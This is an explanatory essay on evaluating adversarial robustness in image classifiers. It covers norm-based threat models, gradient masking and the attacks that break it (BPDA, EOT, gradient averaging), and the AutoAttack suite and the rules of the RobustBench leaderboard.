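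Later studies confirm that robustness to many kinds of change is hard to achieve. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including spatial transformations and colour changes, at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialist networks and chooses among them for each input. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, it correctly classified 18.23% of pictures under all three attack types tested ($L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$). MSD, the training method of *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), reached 15.21% in the same comparison, so the gain on this dataset over seven years seems to be about three points.

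*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks, including "semantic" ones that imitate natural corruptions rather than staying within a norm limit. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, whereas training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones. This gives developers who must choose a single kind of change to train on some reason to choose norm-limited changes.

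### What real attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes imperceptible, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video or add a large border to try to evade a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with either. A spammer composes an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Papers often motivate small-norm defences with an attacker who subtly changes a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars. That attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, and self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

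The norm of a change is not a good measure of how noticeable it is. People hardly notice when a picture is shifted sideways by one pixel, but for most pictures this change is large in every norm discussed here.

The simplest attacker changes nothing and submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and it works better against many defended models than against undefended ones. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiment, $L_\infty$ adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered images from 4.3% to 8.0%, so this attacker would need about half as many attempts.

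Whether that price is worth paying depends on who sends the pictures. Suppose a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers who obey the $L_\infty$ limit, and all errors cost the same. On the figures above, the defended model is more accurate overall when

$$
92.0\,(1-p)+71.0\,p>95.7\,(1-p),
$$

which holds once $p$ exceeds about 5%. If the attackers use $L_1$ changes instead, the break-even share rises to about 18%. If they use the test set attack, the defended model is never the better choice. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for another defence, with a break-even share of 7.1%. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, objects to judging security by the error rate on a standard test set, because it also matters how easily attackers can find an error and repeat it. An attacker who has found a reliable way to cause errors can use it on any picture.

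### Detectable attacks and larger pictures

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* criticises the 8/255 limit as so generous that a simple detector can spot the attacked pictures, although the limit may seem too strict if real attackers can make much larger changes. The detector breaks a picture, or the network's internal response to it, into spatial frequencies and looks for the regular patterns that attacks leave behind. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled an undefended classifier on every picture, but only 0–7% of the attacked pictures escaped detection, depending on the version of the detector. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two older attacks that look for the smallest change that works, also fooled the classifier every time, and 41–55% of their pictures escaped detection.

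The gap between AutoAttack and DeepFool seems to widen with resolution. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, 11% of AutoAttack's pictures fooled the classifier and escaped one version of the detector. At 64 × 64 pixels the figure was 4.3%, while DeepFool's fell only from 53% to 48%. One possible reason is that the same limit permits a larger total change in a larger picture. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ size of about 1.7 at 32 × 32 pixels and about 7 at 128 × 128. Another possible reason is that larger pictures give the detector more data.

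These results show that a fixed attack at the standard limit leaves obvious traces, but not that a detector would stop a determined attacker. The attacked networks had no robust training, and none of the attacks was designed to avoid the detector. In earlier work that Gilmer and colleagues cite, Carlini and Wagner broke many detection methods by taking the detector into account. The experiments also don't show whether the ranking of defences on CIFAR-10 would hold for larger images, though they give a reason to doubt that a limit of 8/255 means the same thing at every resolution.

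### When a permitted change alters the true label

The training objective keeps the label $y$ fixed while $\delta$ ranges over all of $\Delta$, so training still rewards the classifier for the old label if a permitted change turns the picture into something people would label differently. Tramèr and Boneh's $L_1$ limit for MNIST was 10, which allows an attacker to turn ten black pixels white. That may be enough to close the top of a carelessly written 4 and make it a 9, but the protocol still counts only "4" as correct.

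Jacobsen and colleagues named this error excessive invariance in 2019, and several of them, including Tramèr, studied it again in 2020. It is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because the correct answer changes and the classifier's answer does not. A stronger attack cannot expose the error, since the classifier meets the definition of robust accuracy by keeping its answer the same.

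A large $\Delta$ also limits the robust accuracy a classifier can reach. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn every MNIST picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier can give this grey picture only one label, so its robust accuracy cannot rise much above 10%. At smaller limits, only some pictures become ambiguous. Let $h$ be the share of test pictures for which some permitted change would lead people to choose a different label. A classifier that always agrees with people then has a robust accuracy of at most $1-h$. If $h$ were 10%, a true robust accuracy of 95% would mean that the classifier disagrees with people about some permitted version of at least 5% of the pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the problem of this human ceiling in 2024. Gains in robust accuracy above the ceiling make the classifier's judgements worse.

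Excessive invariance also limits how far developers can repair a norm-based protocol by enlarging $\Delta$. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a well-known $L_\infty$-trained MNIST model by altering only the background. The digits remained legible, but the model's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed no knowledge of the model and succeeded after a median of six attempts. The background changes were so large in every norm that a $\Delta$ big enough to include them would also include images of other digits. Training on such a set would teach the classifier to ignore the digit as well as the background.

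### The case for a fixed set

Much of the field accepted these faults because a norm limit is convenient. A program can check it instantly, and every picture close enough to a labelled one is given the same label, so nobody has to look at millions of attacked pictures to decide what they show. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that the large number of papers using the metric shows how quantifiable rules encourage follow-up work. Goodfellow adds that research on small changes can be useful basic science without any direct application to security. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the problem in their 2014 paper as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to others.

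A shared limit also lets researchers build on earlier results. Besides its leaderboard, RobustBench offers more than 80 trained models, which Croce and colleagues intended for use in other tasks and in developing new attacks. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured a robust accuracy of 47% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. By 2021 the leading scores were around 60%, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different attacks, but AutoAttack is a demanding test.

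Research on robustness to several norms has no agreed set of permitted changes. *S2O* (2026) reports "union accuracy", the share of images that withstand $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks alike, for two combinations of limits, one with an $L_\infty$ limit of 2/255 and the other with 8/255. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union robustness" to mean the average of the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ results. An average can differ greatly from the share of images that withstand every attack. Tramèr and Boneh's $L_\infty$-trained MNIST model averaged 38.2% over three norms, but only 6.8% of the images withstood all three.

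There is therefore a strong case for using a fixed set to compare defences, but the set is a guide to general robustness only while gains on it carry over to other changes. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, gains stopped carrying over somewhere between 4/255 and 16/255. Gilmer and colleagues had suggested a remedy that keeps most of the convenience of a fixed set, which is choosing several families of changes that preserve a picture's content and holding some of them back during training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) takes a similar approach, training on $L_\infty$ changes and testing on 23 types of perturbation. Kang and colleagues published the code for their six attacks and advised developers not to train on them. Once developers train on these attacks, the attacks become part of $\Delta$, and a good score no longer shows that a defence can handle changes its developers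 did not foresee.

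## Gradient-based attacks and defences that block gradients

Once a protocol has fixed the permitted changes, evaluators have to search them for one that fools the classifier. For images, they mostly search with gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written $\nabla_x L$, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value rises. An attacker with white-box access can compute it in little more time than a few predictions take.

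### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name is slightly misleading, since the attack climbs the loss.) For an $L_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$, each step is

$$
x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_t),y))\big).
$$

This is the procedure already described for adversarial training. The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}$ keeps the picture within the limit. The attack usually starts from a random picture within that limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda example, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original picture.

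Suppose an attack on a picture with only two colour values, both 96, has a limit of 8 and a step size of 6. Changing the two values by $u$ and $v$ raises the loss by $10u+uv-4v$, so the gradient is $(10+v,\;u-4)$. The classifier gives a wrong label once the loss has risen by more than 60.

1. At the original picture the gradient is (10, −4), so the first value goes up by 6 and the second goes down by 6. The picture is now (102, 90) and the loss has risen by 48, which is not enough.
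2. At (102, 90) the gradient is (4, 2), so both values go up by 6, to (108, 96). The projection pulls 108 back to 104. At (104, 96) the loss has risen by 80 and the classifier is wrong.

FGSM would have moved straight to (104, 88), where the rise is only 48, so this picture would count as robust under a protocol that used only FGSM. Two more steps of PGD lead to (104, 104), the worst permitted picture, with a rise of 112.

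### How a defence can block the search

Suppose the developer now rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 8 before the classifier sees it. A very small change to the picture no longer affects the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD computes a sign of 0 for both values and never leaves the original picture. The protocol counts this as a success for the defence, although (104, 104) still fools the classifier because rounding leaves it unchanged. The score rises only because it now overestimates robustness by more than before.

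This is gradient masking, in which gradients become useless to the attacker while adversarial inputs still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design can cause it. Gradients are shattered when a component such as the rounding step makes them non-existent or wrong. They are stochastic when the defence randomly alters its input or its network, so that a gradient computed on one run does not match the next run. They vanish (shrink towards zero) or explode (grow out of control) when the defence puts the picture through a very long computation, such as many runs of a neural network in a row.

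Developers can mask gradients by accident. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 combined many networks using an error-correcting code. Its program took exponentials and then logarithms of the same numbers, which changes nothing mathematically but made the gradients numerically unstable. The developers had reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Removing the redundant operations and using a better-behaved loss reduced this to below 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong label in turn reduced it to below 5%.

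### Two repairs, and nine defences from 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof and were accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks, which kept to the threat model of each original paper, broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

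Attackers can get around shattered gradients by changing the backward pass. A network computes its prediction from the first layer to the last (the forward pass) and its gradient from the last layer back to the first (the backward pass). The attacker keeps the component that shatters the gradient in the forward pass, but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function that roughly imitates it. If the component rounds its input, the substitute can be a function that returns the input unchanged.

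In the example with two colour values, the attacker's first step leads to (102, 90), as before. The defence rounds this to (104, 88), where the gradient of the undefended classifier is (2, 4). Both entries are positive, so the second step again leads to (104, 96) and fools the classifier. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). When they used the substitute in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack became many times less effective or failed altogether.

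For random defences, the repair is to average the gradient over many draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of the defence's randomness:

$$
\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y).
$$

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws. Suppose one entry of the gradient varies roughly normally from draw to draw, with a standard deviation five times its average. A single draw then gives the right sign about 58% of the time, and an average of 100 draws gives it about 98% of the time.

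One of the nine defences resized each picture at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its developers had dismissed attacking a large number of combinations at once as computationally impossible. But an attacker can estimate the average gradient from a small sample of combinations at each step, and an attack using this method reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

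The table gives the four defences for which Athalye and colleagues quote an original score that is directly comparable with their own.

| Defence | What it does | Problem for gradients | Original score | Score under the repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations (the best of five) | Removes parts of the picture and rebuilds them | Shattered and stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
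| Random resizing and padding | Varies the picture's size and position | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards a more probable one nearby | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

PixelDefend's developers tested it with several classifiers, which presumably explains why Uesato and colleagues started from a score of 75%. Of the remaining three defences, one that switches off parts of the network at random fell to 0%, and a method for detecting attacked pictures fell to 5%. The attack partly succeeded against the third, Defense-GAN, which still classified 55% of MNIST digits correctly.

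The defence that switches off parts of the network shows that the choice of attack can directly favour a design. Its developers had tested it only with a one-step attack, using the gradient from a single random draw. Averaging ten draws per step and correcting a numerical fault broke it.

### Thirteen defences with better tests

Developers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose their thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS to illustrate different ideas, and dropped none after seeing the results. They report that three of the thirteen papers contained no explicit adaptive evaluation, so "nearly all" means ten of thirteen here.

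Breaking these defences required no new techniques. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack that had worked against an earlier defence without adapting it properly to their own. ME-Net, for example, drops pixels at random and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Its developers used BPDA to get past the reconstruction but did not average the gradients over the random choice of pixels. Averaging 40 gradients per step reduced the accuracy of one version from 35% to 15%.

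Mixup Inference blends each picture with others chosen at random. Its developers tested it by averaging the altered pictures from several unsuccessful attacks. A single attack that included the blending in every step reduced accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence.

Correct averaging does not help an attack that optimises the wrong function. The Odds are Odd tested its detector using both PGD and averaging, and reported that it detected 71.4% of attacked pictures. PGD produced pictures that made the classifier unusually confident, which was one of the signs the detector used. Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective so that the classifier's scores for the attacked picture matched its scores for an ordinary picture of another class. Combined with averaging, this attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught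 none of the pictures.

A small error in the attack code can have a similar effect. The developers of one detector left the sign function out of PGD. The gradient of a classifier's loss can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident than when it is uncertain, so without the sign function the steps become tiny. In one setting, this version of PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the usual loss and over 32% of the time with another.

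Some attacks had stopped too early. Ensemble Diversity, which trains several networks to disagree in their second choices, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 under ten-step attacks with a small perturbation limit of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% by tripling the step size, to 20% by running 50 steps, to 10% by running 250 steps, and to 7% by attacking each picture three times. They then used an attack that starts from a misclassified picture and moves back towards the original. Repeating it a few times reduced the accuracy to 0%.

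These two groups of defences seem to have gone through another round of the selection process described earlier. In 2018, defences that blocked plain PGD passed review. By 2020, reviewers also expected to see BPDA and averaging, and defences passed if they withstood the usual form of these attacks. Tramèr and colleagues state the general point as an informal theorem that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust.

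### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) openly designed the defence in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* to hinder the attacker's search for adversarial examples. Because removing these examples seemed so difficult, they asked, "can we design a network whose adversarial examples are evasive rather than eliminated?"

Their method, k-WTA for short, changes only the network's activation function, which determines what each layer passes on to the next. The usual activation function, ReLU, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. k-WTA instead keeps the $k$ largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero.

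Suppose a layer produces the values 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 1.0, and the next layer multiplies them by 1, 2, −2 and 1 and adds the results. With $k=2$, only the two largest values, 5.0 and 3.1, are kept, and the sum is 11.2. If a slight change to the picture raises the third value from 3.0 to 3.2, it replaces the second, and the sum drops to −1.4. With ReLU, the same change would move the sum only from 6.2 to 5.8. In a deep network, a jump in one layer causes jumps in later ones. Between two jumps the gradient is correct, but it gives no information about what happens after the next jump.

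The jumps do not prevent training. Xiao and colleagues argue that different images activate largely different units in a wide network, so a small change to the weights causes jumps for only a few images at a time and hardly affects the average loss. They were also aware of the 2018 attacks and expected BPDA to fail, because they knew of no smooth function that approximates k-WTA and because any approximation errors would build up from layer to layer.

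The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8/255, for the version of k-WTA that keeps a tenth of each layer's values. The reported figure is the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks.

| Network | Unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy, as reported | Robust accuracy, re-tested in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 92.9% | 0.0% | Not re-tested |
| k-WTA, ordinary training | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
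| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | Not re-tested |
| k-WTA, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Four of the five attacks used gradients, with 20 to 40 steps each. The fifth was a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares images on a different network and then tries them on this one. Xiao and colleagues found the results reassuring because black-box attacks are generally weaker than white-box ones. But black-box attacks may not be weaker when gradients are masked. Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed robust accuracy of 50% or less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls this transfer attack weak, and notes that the developers did not consider an attacker who can query the model and has all its training data.

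Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps and found that the loss fluctuated wildly and did not reliably rise. They then replaced the gradient at each step with an average over 20,000 randomly chosen points around the picture:

$$
g(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta_j),y),\qquad M=20{,}000 .
$$

Averaging over nearby points smooths out the jumps and shows the overall slope, even though the network is not random. After 100 attack steps using this averaging, the adversarially trained k-WTA network classified 0.16% of the pictures correctly, so almost all of the reported 50.7% was an overestimate. Someone choosing by reported score would have picked k-WTA over ReLU because it scored seven points higher, and would probably have lost nearly all the robustness that adversarial training provides.

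The successful attack needs two million gradient computations per picture, against 40 for the original PGD test. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is no more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten times as long. This follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which does not include how much computation the attacker uses. A defender could still argue that the extra computation protects against some attackers, but would have to show that no attack needs less, and Tramèr and colleagues did not try to find the most efficient one.

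### Training on a weak attack

Adversarial training did much worse with k-WTA than without it, probably because the training also depends on a gradient attack. Xiao and colleagues trained on images from an eight-step PGD attack, which k-WTA obstructs just as it obstructs the attacks used for scoring, so the network had little chance to learn from really harmful images. Two other defences lost robustness in the same way when their developers combined them with adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

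| Added to adversarial training | Original score | Under a better attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | Over 40% |
| k-WTA | 50.7% | 0.16% | 43.6% |

The figures in the last column come from different attacks and networks, so they are only a rough guide, but each combination seems to have performed worse than it would have without the extra component.

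Training can also produce masking in a network with no unusual component. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain how this happens when developers save time by training on a one-step attack. Such training makes the loss small at a single altered picture, $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$. One way to achieve this is to make the loss small for every permitted change, which is what the developers want. The other is to reach a state in which

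$$
L\big(f(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}),y\big)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big),
$$

so that the one-step attack finds a harmless picture while harmful ones exist elsewhere. In the example with two colour values, one-step training would use only the picture (104, 88). It could bring the loss there down to nothing and leave (104, 104) as damaging as ever. Nothing in the training objective favours the first solution over the second.

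They found signs of the second solution in a large ImageNet classifier trained on a one-step attack. The classifier misclassified 26.6% of the pictures when they computed the attack from its own gradient, and 36.3% when they computed it from a different, undefended network, so an attacker did better without access to the model. The trained classifier's gradients were larger on average than those of an undefended version (0.17 against 0.10), which means they had not vanished but pointed in unhelpful directions. Pictures prepared on the trained classifier were also weaker attacks on an undefended network, which misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those prepared on another undefended network. The researchers compare this to reward hacking, in which a learning system scores well on its formal objective by means its designers did not intend.

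Later research found that the change can happen suddenly. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes an experiment in which accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data). The network still resisted the one-step attack used in training, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures rose, so a developer who monitored only these two figures would have noticed nothing wrong.

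*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, the one-step attack starts to lower the loss on a few training pictures. Penalising such cases during training prevented the collapse. A simpler remedy, which *SORA* (2026) credits to Wong and colleagues (2020), is to start the one-step attack from a random point near the picture. This makes it harder for the network to adapt to one fixed starting point.

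Training on a one-step attack can make a network robust. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that networks trained this way from scratch collapsed, while networks that had already had ordinary training and were only fine-tuned this way remained stable at moderate perturbation limits. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), plain one-step training collapsed in one of three runs that differed only in their random starting values. The other two reached 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, within a percentage point of the best one-step methods in the comparison. Developers need a stronger attack than the one used in training to find out whether a network has become robust.

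### Surviving ideas and later practice

Tramèr and colleagues write that some version of the techniques behind the thirteen defences may well improve robustness, but that a convincing case for this needs a strong adaptive evaluation. Their own results give some evidence of such an improvement. When they attacked the classifier inside ME-Net directly, without its random preprocessing, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never undergone adversarial training. An ordinary network would have fallen to about zero. Training on incomplete images thus seems to have made the classifier slightly more robust, even though the published scores were far too high.

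Some defences classed as "circumvented" failed only partially. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, which trains a separate detector for each class, fell from 55% to 37% in one version and from 30% to 11% in another. Doubling the attack steps and restarting the attack ten times removed only one more point. Tramèr and colleagues thought these figures were probably close to the defence's true robustness, partly because the defence was simple and contained nothing likely to mask gradients.

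All of these re-evaluations date from 2020 or earlier, and practice has changed since. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls training on multi-step PGD the de facto standard for adversarial training. Researchers working on training methods that need less compute now commonly test their networks against much stronger attacks than they train on. For example, the 2025 comparison of one-step methods used both 50-step PGD and AutoAttack. Researchers have also developed automatic checks for masked gradients.

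Tramèr and colleagues had recommended that developers build a new attack around the weakest part of each defence, which is more demanding than running a stronger fixed attack. They also wanted developers to move results from non-adaptive attacks to an appendix, and asked readers not to copy the thirteen attacks as templates, since a defence that resists an attack designed for another defence has passed only a basic check.

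## Standard attack suites and rules of admission

Building a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, and two evaluators may not try equally hard. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) instead proposed AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that anyone can run on an image classifier without choosing settings. Their reason was that even researchers who tried to follow published testing guidelines could overestimate their own defences. RobustBench adopted the suite and added rules of admission that exclude the kinds of defence on which automatic attacks tend to fail.

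### The four attacks in AutoAttack

PGD needs a step size, and a bad choice can make a weak defence look strong, as it did for Ensemble Diversity. AutoAttack's first two components use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size during the attack. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one step. At each checkpoint, APGD halves it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if a full interval at the same step size has not improved on the best loss so far. After each halving, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack explores widely at first and then searches more finely.

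The first component maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is $-\log p_y$ when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of $p_y$. The gradient of this loss almost vanishes when the classifier is very confident, and a classifier can become more confident without changing any of its predictions. Suppose it computes scores of 10, 6 and 2 for three classes, the first of which is correct, giving the correct class a probability of about 98%. If the developer multiplies all the scores by 100, the ranking stays the same, but the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0.

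The second component therefore uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio:

$$
\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}} .
$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example, the loss is $-(10-6)/(10-2)=-0.5$ both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss nine times per picture, each time aiming at a different wrong label.

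The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest change that gives the picture a wrong label, and succeeds if this change is within the limit. It also uses gradients and tries nine target labels. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the picture, using up to 5,000 queries, and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. The attacks run one after another, each only on the pictures for which the earlier ones failed to cause an error.

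The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 models under each attack and shows why Croce and Hein wanted attacks that work in different ways. Level sets and Jacobian regularisation are training methods, and the k-WTA network was adversarially trained.

| Defence | Published score | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
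| Level sets | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| k-WTA | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Against plain adversarial training, the three gradient attacks perform almost equally well. Each of the other defences resists some attacks far better than others. FAB, for example, did not lower the accuracy of the k-WTA network, while Square Attack reduced it from 79.3% to 20.4%. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable across all 49 deterministic models in the study. It was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, whereas APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

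AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models, and the difference was over 10 points for 13 of them. In the remaining case it came within 0.03 points of a result that the developers had obtained with 180 restarts of PGD. For one MNIST model, a mathematical proof gives a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overestimated by at most 0.64 points. (Its developers had designed the training to make such a proof possible, so other models may be harder to measure.)

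The suite also changed which defences looked best. Among 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the two with the highest published scores fell from 68.7% to 36.5% and from 66.9% to 26.9% under AutoAttack. The third, adversarial training with additional unlabelled images, fell only from 62.5% to 59.5% and took first place. The first two were also variants of adversarial training, so AutoAttack does not automatically favour defences of that type. Across the 25 models, published scores were between 0 and 40 points higher than AutoAttack's. Such uneven overestimation makes choosing by score unreliable, and AutoAttack removed much of it.

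### Three restrictions on models

Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that meet three conditions. The examples in the last column include defences from the previous section.

| Condition | Reason | Defences it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient with respect to the picture is not zero in general | Gradient attacks get no direction, gradient-free attacks are weaker, and evaluators would have to adapt methods such as BPDA to each defence | Thermometer encoding and other forms of rounding |
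| The classifier gives the same output each time for the same picture | Averaging over random draws does not always work, and robust accuracy needs a different definition if predictions vary | Random resizing and padding, ME-Net, Mixup Inference |
| The classifier runs no optimisation while making a prediction | Computing gradients through the optimisation is very difficult or expensive | Defense-GAN, models that adapt themselves to each test picture |

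RobustBench's conditions closely match the three causes of masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018, and would have excluded most of the defences those researchers broke. But the conditions also exclude randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, often about 1,000, and combines the answers. Its robustness comes with a probabilistic guarantee that does not depend on how strong the test attacks are. RobustBench does accept provably robust models if they are deterministic.

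Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but considered reliable evaluation more important than accepting every kind of defence. They promised to lift a restriction once a reliable standard test exists for the models it excludes. The restrictions still admit some models that obstruct gradients, such as k-WTA, which has non-zero gradients between its jumps, uses no randomness and runs no optimisation.

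### What the leaderboard has favoured

The best CIFAR-10 model in the list that Croce and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software has a robust accuracy of 73.71% against perturbations of up to 8/255. The list's newest entries date from 2024. Around the end of 2020, the best score on the RobustBench website was 65.87%. The first 21 models in the newer list all contain a Wide ResNet, an image network with unusually broad layers. Most of the leading models seem to combine adversarial training with larger networks and more data.

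Several research groups entered the same method in more than one version, which helps separate the effect of the method from that of resources.

| Difference between two versions of a method | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| With and without extra training pictures, same network (2020) | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| Small and large network (2021) | 58.50% | 66.10% |
| Small and large network (2023) | 67.31% | 70.69% |

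The 2021 method ranks 12th, 19th and 36th, depending only on the network. A lower rank therefore does not show that a training method is worse, because its developers may have had less computing power or data. For this reason, RobustBench marks entries that used extra data.

Gains from larger models and more data seem to be real gains in robustness. In 2021, additional attacks lowered the scores of the three leading CIFAR-10 models by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. The developers of those models ran the additional attacks themselves, so this evidence is weaker than it looks, but it does suggest that AutoAttack had not missed anything obvious.

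It is less clear how much the admission rules contribute to the dominance of adversarial training. Croce and Hein also tested randomised defences, using a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. At 8/255, the best randomised defence scored 45.6%, about the same as plain adversarial training and 14 points below the best deterministic model. So the rule against randomness does not seem to have excluded a stronger type of defence in 2020.

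The rules may have had more influence on what researchers did next. They give researchers who want a place on the leaderboard a reason to improve deterministic networks, and adversarial training has since had several more years of such improvements. Nobody knows what the same effort would have achieved with randomised models or models that adapt at test time. These models are missing from the list because the rules exclude them, so their absence is not evidence about their robustness.

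### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Developers also use AutoAttack on defences that RobustBench would not admit. One of these, "Ensemble everything everywhere", makes copies of a picture at several resolutions and adds random noise and other random changes. It then combines predictions from several layers of the network using a rule called CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax rescales the layers' scores and picks one of the higher ones instead of averaging them. The developers reported high robustness under AutoAttack without adversarial training. They also noted that attacks on the model produced patterns resembling the target class, which is often a sign of a robust classifier.

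In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its developers' code and attacked it in stages, using perturbations of up to 8/255. The attacks in rows four to six each build on the one in the row above. The figures are accuracies on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
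|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack prepared on a version that averages the scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, a different loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per picture from this attack and an adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

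Even plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its larger number of steps helped offset the randomness. The largest single improvement on CIFAR-10 came from preparing the attack on a version of the defence without CrossMax, which had been masking the gradients. A fixed suite would not include this technique, because an evaluator has to understand the defence to know which part to replace.

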